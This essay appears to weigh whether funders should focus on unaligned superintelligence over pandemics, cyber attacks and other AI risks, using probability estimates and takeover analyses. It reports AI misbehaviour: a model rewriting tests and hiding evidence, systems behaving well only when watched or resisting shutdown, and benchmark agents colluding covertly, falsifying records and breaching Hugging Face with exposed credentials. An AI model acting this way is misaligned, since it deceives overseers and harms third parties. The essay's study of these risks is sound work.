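# Why a grantmaker might concentrate funding on unaligned superintelligence over other AI risks

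## The claim, the five risks and the terms used to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence could go wrong in several ways, and grantmakers have limited money to spend on preventing this. Some spread it across defences against engineered pandemics, protection of computer networks, limits on autonomous weapons, and plans for mass unemployment. Others spend nearly all of it on a single danger, a superintelligence that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

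*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk, argues for concentrating funding on unaligned superintelligence. Its author is a small grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money, mostly in grants of less than $50,000. The grants are made through *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round. The author considers engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons, mass technological unemployment and cyber attacks, and puts the existential risk from all four together "somewhere in the low 10s of %s". (An existential risk is the probability, over some stated period, of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.) The author considers unaligned superintelligence far worse, and near-certain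 to cause such a catastrophe if alignment theory is anywhere near its current level. The author therefore funds only work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, which excludes most current AI safety research.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence built with roughly today's alignment theory would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, while the four other risks together come to somewhere in the low tens of percent.
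2. Unaligned superintelligence is the default outcome of the way companies now develop AI.
3. Money can change that outcome.
4. So a grantmaker should concentrate on unaligned superintelligence.

Premise 1 compares a conditional probability with an unconditional one. "Near-certain" is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence before alignment theory improves much, while the "low tens of percent" for the other four risks combined is unconditional. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose near-certain means 95% and the other four risks total 20%. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds such a system, the risk from superintelligence is 76%, nearly four times the total for the other four. If that chance is only 20%, the risk is 19%, about the same as the other four. The author gives no breakdown of the estimates and no time period for them. Testing the premise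 properly requires a separate estimate of each of the five risks and a way to combine estimates that forecasters made for different periods and under different definitions.

The result of that arithmetic depends heavily on premise 2, which the author bases on a change in how companies train AI. Earlier language models mostly learned to mimic patterns in human text. Newer ones also get a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and the author expects continuous learning and massive investment to push capabilities further. The author seems to reason that a system picks up something of how people behave when it is trained to copy them, but may not when it is trained to get results. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public warning, supports the part of the premise about building superintelligence, since it reports that many leading AI companies have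 the stated goal of doing so within the coming decade. It does not follow that what they build will be unaligned. That part needs its own evidence, which belongs with the estimate of how likely unaligned superintelligence is to end humanity's prospects.

The author supports premise 3 from experience, reporting that good, cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones of doubtful value. This is one grantmaker's testimony, and even if it is right, it shows that worthwhile-looking projects exist, but not that they lower the risk. Premise 3 is also in some tension with premise 1, because the further alignment theory is from being good enough, the less likely a $50,000 grant is to get it there. Work aimed at delay partly avoids this problem, since it doesn't need the theory to be finished soon. A funder can test premise 3 by asking what extra money can do against each risk,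 including superintelligence.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if each additional dollar spent on superintelligence does more good than it would elsewhere, including after the best projects are fully funded. If that advantage disappears before the budget runs out, the funder should start with superintelligence and then move some money elsewhere.

The four risks that the LessWrong post sets aside are small only in comparison with unaligned superintelligence. The post gives them a probability of about 10–20%, a range that Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) calls fairly typical of estimates for total existential risk this century, from all causes. For natural disasters, Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) offers a naive baseline of about one in a million per century, give or take an order of magnitude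 or two, so a 20% risk is some 200,000 times larger. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 20% chance would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. All such numbers call for some caution because, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out to Open Philanthropy, people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

### The five risks

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment theory is the attempt to establish, ideally by proof, when this will hold for a system much more capable than the people checking it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still not a superintelligence, because the definition covers "nearly all cognitive work." Keep the Future Human, a website about controlling AI, sets the threshold for superintelligence above "full" artificial general intelligence, a system that matches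 top human experts at essentially every cognitive task.

The five risks are as follows.

- Unaligned superintelligence is a superintelligence with unintended goals that conflict with human survival or control. The usual fear is AI takeover, in which such systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes and nobody can win it back.
- An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that someone deliberately made or altered. AI adds to the danger if it can guide people through laboratory work that they could not manage alone.
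- Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They could make wars easier to start, or let a small group use force without needing the obedience of human soldiers.
- Mass technological unemployment would follow if machines did most paid work more cheaply than people can. The immediate harm is lost income, and the possible existential harm is that people whose labour nobody needs also lose their political power, permanently.
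- Cyber attacks break into, disable or take over computer systems, including those that run power grids and hospitals. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as already able to breach networks autonomously.

The categories overlap. A superintelligence might release a pathogen or seize computer networks as part of a takeover. Such a catastrophe counts under unaligned superintelligence because the AI system chose the goal. The pandemic and cyber categories cover cases where people choose the goal.

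### Disasters people recover from, and those they do not

An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because its damage is permanent. Bostrom's older paper *Existential Risks* contrasts "endurable" disasters, which people recover from or learn to cope with, with "terminal" ones, which annihilate the victims or permanently cripple their prospects. The world wars and the 1918 influenza were endurable, and Bostrom notes that they barely show on a graph of world population. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would also be endurable if the survivors rebuilt.

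Bostrom lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Humanity might stagnate forever without reaching advanced technology, reach it in an irreparably bad form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow, and gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. She also points out that if the definition depends on how things turn out, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe. Estimates for the four risks other than unaligned superintelligence have the same problem, because each depends on a guess about whether people would recover.

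Some funders care so much about this line because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. With eight billion people alive, the last 1% adds only 80 million deaths, but if those people could have rebuilt civilization, their deaths also prevent all later generations from existing.

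Counting future people can reverse a funder's ranking of two projects. Suppose the projects cost the same. Project A lowers by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic this decade that would kill a billion people, after which the rest would recover. Project B lowers by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of an event this decade that would kill all eight billion. In expectation, A saves 10 million lives and B saves 8 million, so a funder who counts only deaths this decade picks A. A funder who also counts future people picks B. Bostrom's most conservative figure for the lives still to come is 10¹⁶, which assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years. A tenth of a percentage point of that is 10¹³ lives, a million times as many as A saves.

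However, the million-fold lead depends on humanity surviving for an extremely long time after this decade. Shulman's notes for Open Philanthropy mention the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a constant 0.1% chance of extinction every year. At that rate, civilization lasts about a thousand years on average. With Bostrom's population of a billion, about 10 billion people would live during those thousand years. A tenth of a percentage point of that is 10 million lives, so the two projects would be roughly equal. Shulman expected the annual risk to fall and civilization to still exist in a million years.

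People also disagree about whether lives that never begin are a loss. Greaves explains that the view that extinction would be enormously bad follows naturally from totalism, which holds that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. This conclusion is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which focus on whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people, and it may not follow at all from views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. People who hold either kind of view might still consider a permanent world dictatorship an extreme catastrophe.

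This dispute hardly affects the argument in the LessWrong post. Anyone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone within a decade expects four billion deaths from it, and can rank it first without considering future generations. The dispute starts to matter at lower probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction this decade means 80 million expected deaths, fewer than the 100 million from a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people. At those odds, a funder would rank superintelligence first only by giving weight to the long-term future.

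Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a percentage point of existential risk removed counts the same whatever the cause, so valuing the future also gives no reason, by itself, to prioritize superintelligence over an extinction-level pathogen. The case for concentrating funding has to rest on how large each risk is and how much a given amount of money would reduce it.

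### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

*Strategic Cause Selection*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes three measures that funders often use to compare causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is whether philanthropic money can produce significant progress, and neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem already gets. The attention a problem gets is often out of proportion to its importance. Cancer, for example, causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding.

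80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three measures into a formula, defining each so that the units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Together they give marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. Neglectedness matters because funding has diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less.

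The formula can rank a smaller danger above a larger one, as some invented figures show. Suppose a large danger carries a 40% existential risk and attracts $500 million a year, while a small one carries a 10% risk and attracts $100 million. Doubling the spending on either would remove 1% of its risk. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.2% on the large danger and by 1% on the small one. If small increases bring a proportional share of that reduction, the extra $1 million removes 0.0008 percentage points of risk from the large danger and 0.001 from the small one, which makes the small one a slightly better use of the money.

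80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so the same danger can look more or less pressing depending on how it is defined. The LessWrong post compares one danger with four others combined, which favors the four on size but hides any single one of them, or any part of one, that might be unusually cheap to reduce.

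The formula also limits how much difference premise 1 can make on its own. No probability exceeds 100%, so if the four other risks together come to 20%, unaligned superintelligence can be at most five times as likely as all four combined, and at most twenty times as likely as a single one at the average of 5%. Tractability varies by more than that. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tractability varies less than 80,000 Hours allows, but still puts the range at two to three orders of magnitude, a factor of between 100 and 1,000. A difference of that size between superintelligence and, say, pandemics would outweigh the difference in probability, whichever risk was more tractable. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it once did, and importance significantly more,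 because it found that problems which look hopeless in year two can become tractable by year five.

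## How likely unaligned superintelligence is to end humanity's prospects

The near-certainty in the LessWrong post is conditional, so a funder can't set it directly beside figures for pandemics or cyber attacks. Splitting the risk into three factors gives a number that can be compared:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(somebody builds superintelligence by a given date) × P(it is unaligned, if they build it) × P(existential catastrophe, if it is unaligned)

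A worried funder might put the chance that someone builds superintelligence at 80%, the chance that it is misaligned if so at 70%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 90%. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 50%. A more hopeful funder might put them at 50%, 30% and 50%, which gives 7.5%. None of the six estimates is outlandish, yet the results differ almost sevenfold. The chance of misalignment contributes most to the gap, because the two funders' estimates of it differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for catastrophe and 1.6 for superintelligence being built.

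The hopeful funder puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if an unaligned superintelligence exists. The funder's unconditional estimate is 7.5%, which is the figure to compare with the unconditional 5% for pandemics.

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. His September estimates for a catastrophic loss of control were 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The coin flip is not a three-year forecast,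 and reading it as one would more than triple his 15% estimate. Estimates of "doom" can also be misread because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, some people mean literal extinction and others mean something broader.

Risk estimates also have to cover the same period to be comparable. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks tied to a single event, such as the creation of a new technology. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5% over fifty years. The creation of superintelligence is closer to a single event, so multiplying its risk by the number of years would count the same risk repeatedly.

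Multiplying the average chance that somebody builds superintelligence by the average chance that it is unaligned can understate the risk, because both chances may depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a funder thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and an 80% chance that it is unaligned. If progress is slow, the chances are 30% and 20%. The averages are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. But the correct figure is the average of 72% and 6%, or 39%, because superintelligence mostly arrives when progress is fast and there is less time to align it. The funder therefore has to estimate the chance of misalignment for the cases where superintelligence is built.

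### A moderate estimate in six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into smaller pieces. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve (65%).
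2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
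6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith originally gave his premises yields about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original premises can be paired to compare them with the three factors, but the match is rough because the systems he considers need not be full superintelligences.

| | Somebody builds it | It is unaligned | Catastrophe follows | Total |
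|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried funder | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Hopeful funder | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Carlsmith, original estimate to 2070 | 52% | 26% | 38% | 5% |

Someone who is slightly too doubtful about every step in a long chain of premises ends up far too doubtful about the conclusion. Six steps at 60% each give the conclusion a probability under 5%, while six at 80% give 26% and six at 90% give 53%. Carlsmith added an appendix to guard against this error. A short chain can make readers too confident, because a single premise such as "if built, it kills us" can hide several others that they would have questioned one by one.

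Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, state the strong form of this view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" means a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. In the formula, they set the chances of misalignment and catastrophe close to 1. The total risk is then roughly the chance that somebody builds it, which is why they want governments to stop everyone from doing so.

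### Whether somebody builds it

Much of the case for superintelligence arriving soon rests on AI systems taking over AI research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess is several months to several years. After that, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which could find the next improvement sooner. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's view that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

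By November Christiano was more specific. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays Christiano's estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. Infobae reports that in the lectures he cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, on which the share of AI systems' work that was acceptable rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

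Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly and for good reason. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful category. In their view, safety depends on how much power a system has over the world, and that power depends on much more than the system's intelligence.

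The point about slow adoption applies well to hospitals and banks but less well to AI research itself, because the companies that build the tools can start using them the same week. Limited computing power is more likely to slow that research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano concedes machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years. On this evidence, the worried funder's 80% and the hopeful funder's 50% both look reasonable for the next ten or fifteen years. For the whole period to 2070, 50% looks low unless governments or companies deliberately stop.

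### How training could produce the wrong goals

Reinforcement learning works by trial and scoring. An AI system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring. They don't write the system's goals, and they have no reliable way to read those goals off the finished product. (A "goal" here is just the outcome that a system's planning steers toward. The argument doesn't require feelings.)

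The scoring may be faulty. If a program scores computer code by running tests, a system can get full marks by changing the tests. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares*, Soares describes an AI that admitted the mistake when users caught it doing this, then changed the tests again and hid the evidence. He infers that the system in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else anyway.

Even perfect scoring wouldn't ensure that a model is aligned, because very different goals can lead to the same scores. The podcast episode *Introduction and AI Risks Overview* illustrates this with an imaginary model called Alex, which ends up with some goal other than being helpful. One version of Alex could want to help people, another could want as much reward as it can get, and a third could have some other long-term aim and have worked out that behaving helpfully serves it for now. All three would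 behave well while people are checking and get high scores, so training that works only through scores can't favor the helpful one.

Punishing bad behavior has the same problem, because a system penalized when caught cheating can learn either to stop cheating or to cheat where nobody looks. Christiano says developers sometimes get the second result. According to Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, some warning signs are likely before a disaster, but they could be confusing, and companies would be under pressure to continue despite them.

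All this makes good behavior in training weak evidence about a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the goals are usually bad. Alex might be the helpful version most of the time, and no one yet has a theory that predicts how often. So informed people can put the chance of misalignment at 30% or at 70% without making an obvious mistake.

### Why a wrong goal could end in catastrophe

Many unintended goals would be harmless. The worry is that a capable planner with almost any large goal would seek more money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these would help it achieve that goal. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it to pursue something else, since it would then achieve less of its current goal. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning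 it up.

The reasoning applies only to systems that plan and whose goals extend far enough into the future that gaining power would help achieve them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, observes that an impatient AI would care less about taking over and be more open to making deals with people. Developers have some influence over how far ahead a system's goals extend, but they are also trying to build systems that can carry out longer and longer projects.

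The case that an unaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity rests on its superior abilities. BetaKit reports Christiano's view that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. According to his lectures, he expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. A more general argument is that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so smarter AI systems could dominate humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much smarter than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Unlike chimpanzees, which had no influence over human evolution, humans can also shape the AI systems they build.

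Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures, which works for AI systems too weak to do lasting damage. If a system strong enough to take over has the wrong goals, nobody gets to study the failure and try again, so whatever people learned from weaker systems has to work on the stronger one the first time. Yudkowsky wrote a post about this in May 2026 under the heading of "irretrievability", and *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) discusses the post.

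Carlsmith allows more room for recovery by putting the fifth premise at 40%. By that stage in his argument, AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, which people would notice. They might then fix the problem, restrict the systems or stop building them. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe therefore disagree largely about whether serious failures would come before the fatal one, and whether governments and companies would respond to those failures in time.

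### The case for expecting better

Several reviewers thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book skipped steps in its argument. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the idea of having only one attempt at alignment depends on AI capabilities jumping suddenly, and that the book does too little to show that this will happen. If progress is gradual, each generation of systems is only a little stronger than the one people have already tested. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that an imperfectly aligned AI is not necessarily catastrophically misaligned. It might want something slightly different from what its makers intended and still prefer a safe share of what it wants to a risky war with humanity. Both objections weaken the book's claim of near-certainty, but they have little effect on Carlsmith's estimate, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump and already gives misalignment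 and disaster separate probabilities.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

Some researchers expect alignment to improve as AI gets more capable. A more capable model better understands what people mean, so it should make fewer mistakes from taking instructions too literally. Companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers won't pay for assistants that ignore them. More capable models can also help with alignment research. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a system that understands an instruction will act on it. A system trained for high scores may understand that its makers would object to a shortcut and take it anyway.

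Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety need not depend on getting a system's goals right. They say organizations already handle unreliable people and software by limiting access, monitoring activity and auditing results. They also say nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable in less important jobs. This is probably right about most AI systems in most companies, but it assumes that the limits hold and that a system that behaves well in a minor job will still do so when it has more to gain from behaving badly.

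A cruder version of the optimistic case relies on competition. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan argues that no single system can take control of the future, because many AIs will be competing and somebody has to pay for every data center. But competition among AIs would not obviously protect people who are too weak to compete. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research list an industrial race between AIs as one reason humans might not survive, because any AI that spent resources on keeping people alive could fall behind.

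Kapoor and Narayanan make a more basic objection in their essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. In Shapira's *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, the forecaster Eli Goldfine makes a similar point, that there is no set of past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Christiano agrees about the missing base rate and calls every figure, including his own, a subjective opinion. But funders who decline to write down a number still have to divide their money, and how they divide it implies one. Carlsmith similarly replies that people's actions often amount to bets on the future, whether or not they make forecasts. The objection does justify using a range and distrusting any decision that would change if the estimate moved by a few percentage points.

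People can doubt the classic arguments for AI risk and still value work on reducing it. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces a researcher who criticises those arguments but still ranks AI safety and governance well above most other areas, because there are plausible ways to help and few people work on them.

### The July incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving that the break-in worked. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests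 AI systems.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. They had a universal cheat for producing flags within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

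They didn't use it, because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and some sabotaged their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 of them had joined the attack and were running their own code on the company's servers.

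The attack counts against the claim that alignment will improve with capability. The agents understood their instructions well enough, and their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The attack also counts against relying on limited access, since nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records.

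The incident is weaker evidence about takeover. When agents discussed faking their records, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. Christiano thinks the episode followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two big escalations: the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take control of everything. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he describes the harm from this and similar events as very small, though he thinks much more powerful systems trained the same way might do irreversible harm.

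The setting was also unusual. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and cheating was the only way to score on an impossible task, so the 90% participation rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* records that at least one agent refused to take part. A reader there criticized OpenAI's terms for the inquiry as extremely restrictive. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which are the two questions that matter most for superintelligence. There is better evidence on whether the incident was isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other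 incidents across all the major AI companies.

Suppose the hopeful funder, who starts at a 30% chance of misalignment, judges such an incident twice as likely if current training leads to unaligned superintelligence as if it doesn't. The odds of misalignment then go from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%, and the total risk rises from 7.5% to about 11.5%. The incident alone would raise the chance of misalignment to the worried funder's 70% only if it were more than five times as likely, rather than twice, which is hard to defend given how strange the test was.

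### Company ratings and expert warnings

A company's own safety tests can be evidence of both higher and lower risk. If tests showed that a new model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, and the company cancelled the launch, the model's behavior would be a further sign of misalignment, but the cancellation would be the sort of correction that Carlsmith's lower estimate allows for. Such tests would still miss a model that behaved well only while being tested.

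Anthropic rated misalignment risk for its Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". This is some evidence that a very capable model can behave acceptably, and it should slightly lower the estimated risk from superintelligence. But a company's rating of its own product covers only one model at one level of ability. The risk may be low because the model couldn't do much damage or because it wouldn't try, and neither reason necessarily applies to a system that could take over. If the model knew it was being tested, the rating would also be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

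The numbers in Christiano's lectures are his own judgment, and he doesn't claim to have a model that produces them. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, and until recently led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He also sits on a committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Infobae repeats the website Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps AI safety groups raise money, and its view that it would be cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

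Raj says he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, which is close to the LessWrong post's conditional claim. Yet his September figure for the next three years was 15%, because he allowed that superintelligence might take longer, alignment might improve and people might slow down. A funder can therefore accept nearly all of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and still put the probability well below 50% for a particular period.

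### Takeover and extinction

The third factor includes takeovers that leave billions of people alive. The LessWrong post predicts instead that neither Earth nor biological life would remain. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average.

Greenblatt argues that if AI systems with total power had no interest in people, everyone would probably die as a side effect of industrial growth, for example because the machines boiled the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival would be enough to make it worthwhile. He puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%, either because the AIs care a little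 about people or because some other party would reward them for sparing people. If the preference exists, he thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that it fails to save anyone, because of competition, impatience or neglect. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a preference exists and saves people.

He estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, after allowing for AIs that care more than slightly about people or don't want rapid growth. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings expected deaths to around half of all people.

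The 85% estimate is open to doubt. One reader of the notes put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who managed to instill real concern for humans would probably have avoided a takeover in the first place. Under that estimate, most takeovers would lead to extinction. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that the death toll would be intermediate. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because he thinks people would fight back rather than die passively while industry expanded around them.

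Greenblatt says this dispute shouldn't change most people's actions much, because a takeover would ruin humanity's long-term prospects whether or not people survived it. That seems right for a funder who cares about the long-term future, but the dispute matters more to one who counts only people alive now. If we treat every catastrophe in the formula as a takeover and use Greenblatt's figures, the worried funder's 50% chance of catastrophe implies a 12.5% chance of extinction and about two billion expected deaths, while the hopeful funder's 7.5% implies just under 2% and about 300 million.

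A hypothetical pandemic with a 10% chance of killing a billion people this decade has an expected toll of 100 million deaths. Even 300 million expected deaths is three times that, if the 7.5% also refers to this decade. If the risk is instead spread evenly over forty years, the expected toll is 75 million deaths per decade, and the pandemic is the larger danger to people now alive.

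## Whether engineered pandemics could be existential

The pandemic in that comparison would leave seven billion people to rebuild, so it would not be existential. An engineered pandemic would have to kill far more people to rival unaligned superintelligence as an existential risk, and researchers disagree about whether any disease could.

### From a record death toll to extinction

It is easy to imagine a pandemic worse than any in history. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and the sixth-century plague of Justinian may have killed 25 million, over a tenth of the world's population. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives these figures and also tries to estimate the chance that a biological weapon wipes out humanity. A pathogen that killed 15% of people today would kill 1.2 billion, exceeding both the death toll of the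 1918 influenza and the share of the population killed by the plague of Justinian.

For civilization to collapse, governments, trade and food supplies would have to stop working across most of the world for years. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* treats a pandemic that kills more than half of all people as a real possibility, but no pandemic has ever killed that share of the world's population. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europeans without ending European civilization. Toby Ord, a philosopher who rates engineered pandemics among the larger existential risks, concludes from such plagues that civilization would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide.

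An engineered pandemic would be existential if it caused human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The nearest precedents come from North America, where several European diseases reached peoples who had no immunity to them. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. The same death rate worldwide would leave 160 million people alive, and a death rate of 99.99% would leave 800,000. The survivors would still have tools, books and farmland, but they would be scattered and lack nearly every kind of specialist. Nobody knows how small a population could be and still rebuild.

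### Why the last survivors are hard to reach

Disease rarely drives a species extinct. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found recorded cases mainly among amphibians, plus one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. They also list reasons to doubt that disease could drive humans extinct. A pathogen would have to reach remote communities and kill even people with rare genetic resistance, while doctors and governments worked to stop it. Evolution may also favor less lethal strains, because a strain that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread.

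People also change their behavior during a pandemic. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) mentions evidence that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A much deadlier disease would presumably frighten people into stricter isolation. The forum post *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that a pandemic could be a global catastrophe, but argues that people in bunkers and other isolated places make extinction unlikely.

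A disease cannot notice survivors and try another way to kill them, as a hostile superintelligence could, and this greatly affects the odds of extinction. Suppose that 1,000 isolated communities remain and each has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If a single cause decides all their fates, the chance is 99%. An argument that a pandemic could cause extinction therefore needs to identify something that links the fates of people who live far apart.

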